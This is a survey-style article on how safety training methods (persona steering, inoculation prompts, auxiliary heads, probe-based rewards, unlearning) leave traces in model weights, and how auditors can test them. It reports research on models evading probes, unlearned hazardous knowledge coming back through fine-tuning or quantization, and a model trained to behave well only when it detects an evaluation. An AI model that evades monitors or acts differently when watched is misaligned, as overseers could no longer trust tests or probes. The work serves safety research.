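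A defence can also change behaviour that the developer didn't think to measure. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models against hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests in one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the hallucination score remained at 77.3%. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the steering vector may have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on Llama 3.1 8B the success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of Qwen2.5 runs at different steering strengths, so that test would not have revealed the changes.

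### Protection that depends on the prompt

A model might learn to associate the trait with the vector or prompt, and behave well only because that cue is missing. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect. The effect explained little in the main experiments of Grant and colleagues, where models trained with random or neutral prompts kept at least 95% of the undefended model's evil score.

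The results still depended heavily on the system prompt used in the test. Grant and colleagues had trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the inoculated one, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that both defences had almost eliminated the trait.

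Other prompts can bring a suppressed trait back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculated models that had trained on insecure code, obvious lies or answers in the persona of Hitler. The models appeared well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own outputs or the data included written reasoning. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

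In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that recovered the behaviour most strongly produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. An auditor who knows the inoculation prompt can therefore start with variations on it, including ones that ask for the opposite. Replacing ordinary words with an invented token doesn't reliably contain the behaviour either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), all three of the new prompts it tested increased misbehaviour, although none had done so before the model trained on risky advice.

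## What do auxiliary heads and probes leave in a model after they are removed?

Auxiliary heads and probes leave behind any changes that their gradients, or rewards based on their scores, made to the remaining layers. Sometimes there are none, but training with SafeKey's two heads, which are later discarded, lowered the share of very harmful answers by 6 to 7 percentage points. In another experiment, training on three outputs with no assigned meaning was enough for a network to learn to recognise handwritten digits.

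### One loss, three placements

A developer who adds a head to a network usually minimises a joint loss,

L = L_main + λ · L_aux,

where L_main is the loss on the main task, L_aux is the head's error and λ sets how much that error counts. Let h be the activations that the head reads. The lasting effect depends on the gradient that L_aux sends back through h. A stop-gradient (sg) on the head's input controls this. The head can read h itself, the detached copy sg(h), or the combination 2·sg(h) − h. All three have the same value, but their derivatives with respect to h are 1, 0 and −1.

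Suppose a shared layer multiplies an attribute z, which is 1 or −1, by a weight w = 0.5. The head then multiplies the result by v = 1 to guess z. The head's squared error is (1 − vw)² = 0.25. The table shows one training step with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, leaving out the main loss.

| Head reads | Head's loss | v after one step | w after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sg(h), detached | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
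| h, attached | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| 2·sg(h) − h, reversed | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.4 |

The head learns the same thing in every row. A detached head reads the attribute without changing the shared layer, an attached head makes the layer carry more of the attribute, and a reversed gradient makes the layer carry less. Deleting the head removes its weights, v, but leaves the shared layer's weights, w.

The certificate decoders that Cloud and colleagues used to check gradient routing were detached heads, so they could measure the encoding without altering it. A detached head can still have small effects on the rest of the model. For example, if the training software caps the total size of the gradient across all parameters, a large gradient in the head shrinks the updates to the other parameters.

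### SafeKey's attached heads

Reasoning models usually begin by restating the user's request. Zhou and colleagues found that the next sentence tends to show whether the whole answer will be safe, and that by then the model often has enough information to recognise an unsafe request. They collected 148 restatements from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) that had succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter model. When they showed the same model only the restatements, it recognised 80.4% of the requests as unsafe.

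SafeKey's two heads are meant to strengthen this signal before the model writes the decisive sentence. One head takes the final layer's activations averaged over the request and the restatement. The other uses only the restatement, which may still be informative when the request is disguised. The heads' loss has a weight of 0.2. It applies only after 60% of training because adding it earlier interfered with ordinary language learning. A separate task trains the model to write the decisive sentence from the restatement alone, with the request hidden.

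Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5, averaged over six test sets.

| Model size | Ordinary safety training | With the two heads | With the heads and the masking exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 25.6 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| 8 billion | 23.2 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
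| 14 billion | 17.6 | 11.6 | 11.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the heads. The full method also made the models answer fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share they answered fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, on top of a drop of 10 to 17 points from ordinary safety training.

Zhou and colleagues trained detached heads for comparison, to check that the attached heads had changed the activations. The detached heads' loss hardly fell, while the attached heads' loss was lower throughout. But Zhou and colleagues also switched off the language-modelling loss in the detached run, which froze the whole model, so some of the difference may come from continued language training in the attached run. The column for ordinary safety training is a better control, because a detached head would have left roughly that model behind.

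### Multi-token prediction heads

The most widely used auxiliary heads today predict tokens beyond the next one, a purpose unrelated to safety. Many language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, are trained with such heads. After training, developers can discard the heads or use them to generate text faster, by having them draft several tokens for the main model to check. The heads' gradients reach the shared layers during training whether or not developers later keep the heads.

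In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) trained models of four sizes with and without three such heads. At every size, the heads made the main model slightly worse at predicting the next word. The table below shows the results for the models with 1.2 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the last three rows, Teoh discarded the heads and fine-tuned the models on maths or code.

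| Test | No extra heads | Standard heads | Soft-MTP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval), solved within 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |

The heads therefore have an effect on the shared layers that survives further training, but it is small. The largest gap in the table is eight of HumanEval's 164 problems.

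Soft-MTP, the method in the last column, is a gradient-only intervention. Suppose an extra head gives the correct word a probability of 0.3, and the main model, which sees more of the text by the time it predicts that word, gives it 0.7. The head's error is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Teoh splits this into the gap between the head and the main model, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the main model's own error, 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The main model's error is noisy because it depends on which word comes next. This error made up about 80% of the extra heads' gradient in the shared layers, and a step along that part of the gradient raised the next-word loss, while a step along the part from the gap lowered it.

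Soft-MTP removes the noisy part by adding sg(h′) − h′ to the main model's activation, where h′ is the extra head's activation for the same word. This term equals zero in the forward pass, so it changes no predictions. In the backward pass, it adds +0.3 to the head's gradient, which cancels the −0.3. The table therefore compares two models whose training differed only in the backward pass.

It is harder to establish whether the extra heads change what the shared layers represent, and not only how well they predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect this from a related method, which trains a small extra network to predict the model's next activation from its current one and the next word. They prove that if this prediction and next-word prediction are both perfect, each activation must contain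 everything in the preceding text that helps to predict the rest. Next-word training alone doesn't guarantee this, because the model can look back at earlier words whenever it needs them. Real training only approximates the theorem's conditions. The extra network isn't needed after training.

This method applies a stop-gradient to the target activation, as does *LightMTP* (2026), whose head also predicts the model's own later activations. In both cases, gradients from the prediction error still flow back into the model through the head's input activation. A reviewer who finds a `detach` in the code for an auxiliary loss therefore has to check whether it applies to the input or the target before concluding that the head reads the model's activations without training the model.

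### Reversed gradients and hidden attributes

Researchers have used reversed gradients to make a network discard information about an attribute that should not influence its decisions, such as an author's race or gender. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the network's activations. The reversed gradient trains the network to make that prediction fail.

In one experiment in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative while an adversary tried to predict the tweeter's race, as inferred from location and wording. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. But a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, trained on the same tweets after the network was finished, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on unseen tweets.

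| Main task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary performed close to chance in all four cases. A developer who watched only the adversary would have concluded that the attribute was gone, even where almost all of the original leak remained. Larger adversaries, stronger reversal and groups of adversaries helped, but none removed the attribute completely.

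The one-number example shows how an adversary can fail while the information is still there. If training continues with the reversed gradient and very small steps, w falls to 0 and then becomes negative, because the head's gradient still pushes it down. When w reaches −0.5, v is back at 1. The head then predicts the wrong sign every time, but a new head with v = −2 would recover z exactly. Training has made the head fail at that point, which is easier than removing the attribute.

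### Outputs that mean nothing

In SafeKey and the tweet experiments, the head's labels at least show what the model is meant to learn from it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training signals that appear unrelated to that trait. One of their experiments used a head with no labels.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times. Each network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a digit label. The students still classified 55.3% of real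 digits correctly on average, against 10% by chance, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

The student's digit outputs never receive a gradient, so they keep their starting weights. They work because training has moved the weights in the layers beneath them toward the teacher's.

Under the original theorem, if the teacher has taken one small training step from a starting point it shares with the student, a small step by the student to imitate the teacher cannot, to a first approximation, move the student against the teacher's step, whatever inputs and outputs are used for the imitation. Let Δ be the teacher's step and J the matrix of derivatives of the spare outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's spare outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its dot product with Δ is proportional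 to the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative. The argument depends on the shared start because the outputs of two networks with unrelated starting parameters differ for reasons that have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

The theorem covers a single step, so Kitkana and Arora measured what happens over a whole training run. The student's gradient pointed towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. When they removed the helpful component wherever it appeared, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the tiny alignment matters. However, they did not edit the steps that pointed away from digit classification, so their intervention also biased training against it.

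A weaker defence, which at first keeps the student's spare outputs close to their starting values, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%. The mechanism may differ in language models, where *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to something like a steering vector. That explanation doesn't apply to the digit network, because training only the constants added at each layer left accuracy near chance.

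### Probes as a source of reward

Developers can use a probe to train a model as well as monitor it, for example by scoring how dishonest an answer appears from the model's activations. They can use the score in three ways, which differ in how directly the model can learn to evade the probe.

| Use of the score | Gradient flows through the probe | Score depends on the trained model's activations |
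| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the loss | yes | yes |
| Reward, with the probe on the live model | no | yes |
| Reward, with the probe on a frozen copy | no | no |

When a probe's score is included in the loss, the gradient specifies how to change the model's activations to lower that score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that comply with harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the probe's loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved their activations across the probe's boundary without removing the behaviour. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness dropped substantially.

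The same method raised a reasoning model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. But a probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying a good one. When the method was applied to harmfulness, the trained models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and otherwise often produced garbled text or changed the subject. For example, one answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

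A probe that keeps learning while the model trains against it resembles Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, and here too a new classifier could recover the property afterwards. New linear probes scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Elazar and Goldberg counted such recovery as a failure because they wanted to remove the information, but it helps an auditor who wants to keep monitoring the model. However, the main test used answers from a fixed dataset, so it shows that the model still distinguishes such texts, which is slightly different from detecting the model's own misbehaviour.

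When a probe on the live model is used as a reward, training doesn't use the probe's gradient, but the model can still happen to produce activations that score well, and training will reinforce them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner on this kind of reinforcement learning, in which standard linear probes were vulnerable to evasion but more complex probes resisted it.

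When probes run on a frozen copy of the model, the copy reads text that the trained model writes. The score isn't computed from the trained model's activations, so the trained model can raise it only by writing something different. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this set-up to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes to imitate a larger model that had checked individual claims using web search. During training, one probe flagged doubtful claims, Gemma chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Using probes cost about a ninetieth as much as having the larger model score everything.

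Gemma made 58% fewer false claims, but most of that reduction requires the probes to stay in place. Inserting retractions and corrections into the text as Gemma writes accounts for 35 percentage points, mainly because later claims then build on fewer mistakes. Another 13 points come from the repaired claims themselves. Only the remaining 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, so users who received the model without the probes would get only that reduction. The trained model doesn't seem to achieve it by saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before.

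Prasad and colleagues also moved the scoring probes from the frozen copy to the trained model. When they selected the best of 32 attempts by probe score, about as many claims were properly corrected or retracted as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The probes could therefore still rank the attempts, although training had optimised against them. This comparison used one training run, and *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, calls it "only a first data point". The paper accepts that harder optimisation might still teach a model to evade the probes.

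A probe can also keep working and still be a poor guide for choosing actions. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studied a robot-control model whose internal features tracked the phase of a task and, in a small pilot, its outcome. The researchers generated several candidate movements and chose those with the highest feature score. The scores rose a great deal, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, no better than with random choices. Without any such selection, the model succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, and the experiment involved no training, so the model had not learned to evade the score. The features were correlated with success, but selecting for them did not produce it.

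### The dispute over training on internals

Some safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. In February 2026, after critics objected to Goodfire working on it, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*.

Nanda mainly argues that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. An intervention also doesn't have to be unbreakable. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so the intervention only has to be harder to break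 than the intended behaviour is to learn.

Critics replied that auditors need a detector that has never been used in training. If developers train on behaviour, auditors can still check the written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable they can check the activations. Once developers train on activations, auditors have no fallback left. A clean result might then mean that the model is safe or that its internals have become misleading. One commenter added that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone proves that it causes concealment, when they should first have to prove that it doesn't.

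Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that damage to a linear probe need not affect the others. Nanda also questioned how much there is to lose, since no lie detector is yet good enough to trust. Nanda worries less about reinforcement learning when no gradient flows through the probe. A commenter expected that to be worse, because a gradient would break only the probe it passes through, while trial and error might find behaviour that escapes many probes. Nanda replied that nobody yet knows how easy probes are to break, and that ordinary reward models, which are in effect probes on the last layer, don't seem to have harmed interpretability much.

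Nanda worried most that regularly retraining the probe might eventually leave a model that no probe can read. The September 2026 experiments on harmfulness and honesty are evidence against this, at least for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and short training runs. They also weaken the case for fixed probes, which stayed replaceable but didn't improve behaviour.

Keeping a model's internals out of training doesn't guarantee that probes will keep working either. Wehner and Fritz trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer less toxic answers, choosing the preferred answers with either a text classifier or a probe on the original model. New probes for toxicity scored 0.77 after training with the classifier and 0.93 after training with the probe. When they put the probe's score in the loss instead, new probes scored at least 0.957, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, but toxicity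 fell only from 38% to 35%. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy.

None of these experiments involved a model that had learned to conceal something from its developers, which is the case the critics care about most. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes also had the same linear design as the training probes and read the same layer, so the fact that they still worked is weak evidence about whether a different kind of detector would fail at the same time.

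## What do behavioural tests miss in a model trained this way?

Behavioural tests can miss capabilities that remain in a model's weights but don't show on the tested inputs. In one experiment, a language model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels reproduced about as little of their text as a model fine-tuned without them. Rounding the first model's weights to 4 bits brought most of the text back.

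Behavioural tests look only at a model's outputs, so they can't show whether unwanted knowledge has gone from its weights. Most of the evidence for this comes from unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose a capability, usually by changing the loss. The same limit applies to gradient-only interventions such as gradient routing.

### Same outputs, different weights

Models that are behaviourally equivalent under a test, as Santos-Grueiro defines the term, may still act differently on inputs outside that test. Even networks that give the same output on every possible input can have internal differences that matter.

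The table compares two tiny networks whose developer wants them to forget how to copy a number. Each network has two units. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight and then an outgoing weight, and the network adds the two results. The last row shows the effect of one training step to relearn copying, using an input of 1, a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Cancelling network | Disconnected network |
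| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1, incoming and outgoing weight | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Unit 2, incoming and outgoing weight | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Output for any x | 0 | 0 |
| Output after deleting unit 2 | x | 0 |
| Output for x = 1 after one training step | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish these networks, because both output 0 for every input. But in the cancelling network, unit 1 still copies the input and unit 2 subtracts the copy. Deleting unit 2 restores the skill completely, and one training step recovers twice as much of it as in the other network.

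Some differences in weights don't matter. *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing* (2022) describes two neurons that swap places and keep their connections. The weight tables then look different, but only the numbering of the neurons has changed. Other differences reflect how a network is organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two small networks that each draw a butterfly. Varying their weights in random directions showed that their internal organisation was clearly different.

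### Four things that outputs leave open

A model's outputs on a fixed test don't settle at least four things:

- Where the model stores a capability. In the toy example, one network keeps the skill in unit 1 and the other doesn't have it.
- How easily a removed capability returns.
- How the model responds to further training. Llama models with different safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, for example, gave equally safe answers until someone fine-tuned them.
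- What an absent module would add. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned up one of GRAM's modules from zero to full strength, the restricted capability rose to the level of an ordinary model and general performance stayed the same. Tests without the module give no hint of this.

Researchers have measured the second of these most thoroughly, with relearning tests.

### Relearning after unlearning

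A simple relearning test trains a model on the forgotten facts and checks whether it then knows them. If it does, the training may have taught them afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts into two sets that share almost no information. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn both sets, retrained it on 628 questions from one, and tested it on 157 questions from the other. A model that had lost the second set should have scored close to chance on those 157 questions.

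For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. Most of the facts were therefore still in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model they knew contained hidden information. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was then 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. In a model that had never learned the birthdays, the same retraining produced an accuracy of at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

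The test can still miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a model hides each fact separately, because exposing some facts would not expose the rest. Their results also differed when they applied ordinary unlearning to birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, so experiments with newly taught facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

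More determined questioning can recover some of the knowledge that remains after unlearning. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. But Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, showed that even optimised prompts can miss a lot. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology with five prompt-based attacks and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

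| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would have found almost none of the knowledge in the model trained with representation rerouting, although most of it was recoverable. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model's writing was often not fluent, so it isn't a useful counterexample.

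*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) suggests that a small change to a model's last layers can greatly alter its output probabilities while leaving its deeper features intact. Accuracy then collapses, but brief training restores it.

### Equal scores, different durability

Newer methods resist relearning better, but a developer can't identify them from the score after unlearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's test on knowledge of cyberattacks. One addition they tested, CIR, edits the gradient before each update by removing the part that lies along the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Their own addition, MCU, changes the unlearning loss so that it ignores those directions.

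| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking, an unlearning method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

CIR alone is best in the first column of results, but the combination is best after relearning. The first and last unlearned models differ by 1.4 percentage points before relearning and by 24.2 afterwards.

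Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training. In this model, relearning for T steps undoes a fraction 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change that unlearning made along a direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. A relearning attack that undoes 90% of the change along one direction undoes only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which are the easiest to restore.

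### What fast relearning proves

Fast recovery isn't always evidence of hidden knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model then answered more questions correctly about other fictitious authors, whom it could not have known. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped it guess.

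Optimised prompts can supply answers too. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, and that answering 55% of a 1,300-question test requires about 1,430 bits. They trained a model on the test's answers and used that model to optimise a prefix, which raised the accuracy of a model without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%.

A relearning test needs a control, ideally a model that never learned the material. *UNO* (2025) used such controls for image generators. After brief retraining, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control did on handwritten digits, but more on faces. Without the control, the digit models' partial recovery could have looked like a failure of unlearning.

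The choice of relearning data can also make hidden knowledge look absent. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences with the same structure as the forgotten text restored almost everything after about 24 steps, while sentences that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect.

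Models that never learned the material set a much higher standard for resistance to relearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In the experiments with routed models, relearning took about as much data as it did for filtered models, which is better evidence that the material was removed than a low score before relearning.

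### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights, for example to 4 bits each, can bring back unlearned material without any further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The table shows how much each model's continuations of Harry Potter passages overlap with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unlearning method raised the loss on the novels while keeping the model's predictions on related texts close to the original model's.

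| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the novels, then unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last two models are almost indistinguishable by this measure at full precision, but at 4 bits the unlearned model scores nearly as high as the one that was never made to forget. Across the methods that try to preserve other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

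This happens because unlearning changes each weight very little. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 200/8 = 25 and 8-bit rounding uses steps of 200/128, or about 1.56. A change of 1 has a 4% chance of moving a randomly placed weight to a different 4-bit value, but a 64% chance of moving it to a different 8-bit value. Most weights in the 4-bit model therefore have the same values they would have had without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

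Newer methods avoid much of this. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's other abilities. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports forgetting that survives 4-bit rounding. Its method looks for weights in a broad region where the model performs as intended, so that they stay in that region after rounding. Testing the rounded model before release would have exposed the original failure, which was missed because only the full-precision model was tested.

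### What doesn't pass through the outputs

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that models with the same behaviour can have different weights. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher in this study was a 100-million-parameter model trained only on English. It was distilled into two students, one that already knew English and Korean and one that started with random weights.

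Both students learned to match the teacher's output probabilities almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student learned Korean quickly, while the new student was about as slow as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The same happened when the skills were multiplication and division. Since the students' outputs had been nearly the same, the difference in learning speed must have come from their weights.

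A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The teacher was a bilingual model that had unlearned Korean by a standard method, so it still held the language in a recoverable form. A fresh student trained only on this teacher's outputs did not produce good Korean either, but it learned the language much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. In some cases the student was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

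So most of what made relearning easy for the teacher was in its weights, and little of it passed to the student through the teacher's outputs. The student's random start probably matters, because in the subliminal learning experiments, the students that acquired a skill from outputs that seemed unrelated to it had started with the same weights as their teacher.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between the two extremes, by shrinking the unlearned model's weights and mixing in random noise before distillation. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned what had been removed, and the longer distillation took to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation to produce.

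Distillation has limits as a remedy. The student can inherit whatever the teacher still reveals, and distillation worked less well when the first unlearning step had been poor. On a more realistic test with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little distillation data, only 0.015% of the size of the original training set. According to *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), distillation can also unintentionally alter what a model memorises and how well it protects private data, and ordinary task scores don't show these changes.

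### Which model did the test cover?

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, and a modular model can have many configurations. GRAM's four modules allow 16. The largest number of modules tried, 20, would allow more than a million.

The main results in Roland and colleagues cover the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four modules. They don't cover the ten combinations of two or three modules. The good result with all four is encouraging, but a particular pair could still cause a problem, for example by enabling something that neither module does alone.

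Behavioural tests also miss the effects of any training done after them. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM after pretraining, and they don't know whether the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot would strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer would have to repeat the tests on the chatbot.

Deleting a module can also change the result of a safety test. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the model often cheated before deletion and almost never afterwards. Both results are correct, but only the second describes the model meant for users. If a developer publishes the weights of both adapters, users can run either version, so both results matter.

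### When testing the outputs is enough

For many decisions, a developer doesn't need to know what remains in the weights. If users can only send requests and read answers, knowledge that no request can elicit doesn't affect them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to access could be sufficient.

Behavioural evidence is strongest when the tested configuration is the one users receive, the weights stay private, and the test inputs resemble real use. If a model fails on none of 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1%. That conclusion doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model or where the model stores what it learned. Such a test is enough to decide, for example, whether a customer-service model gives acceptable answers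 to ordinary questions.

Fine-tuning services are a borderline case, because customers can change the weights without seeing them. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no tested unlearning method withstood fine-tuning attacks. But a provider that keeps control of the weights can reapply the unlearning update with little compute after each customer's training, then test the model before releasing it.

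Random sampling is a much weaker guide to what people can extract when they search for the rare request that works. Access to the weights helps auditors here, even if users will never have it. For 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract.

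Relying on outputs also makes sense only if a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model, using ordinary methods, so that it complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked that signal. Such a model can pass any number of tests that contain the signal. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of querying will find.

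## How can an auditor examine the finished weights?

An auditor who has the weights can test most claims about what a training method left behind, if each test has a control. In one model, for example, deleting the parts meant to hold knowledge of hazardous biology lowered the model's score on that subject from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts barely changed it. The developer had therefore identified parts that mattered. But guessing would have scored 25%, so the rest of the network still held much of that knowledge.

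An auditor can run the tests below without access to the training run. They need only the finished weights and sometimes an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before the training in question). Each test can produce a false pass, which supports a wrong claim, or a false alarm, which appears to refute a correct one.

| Developer's claim | Test | Control | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
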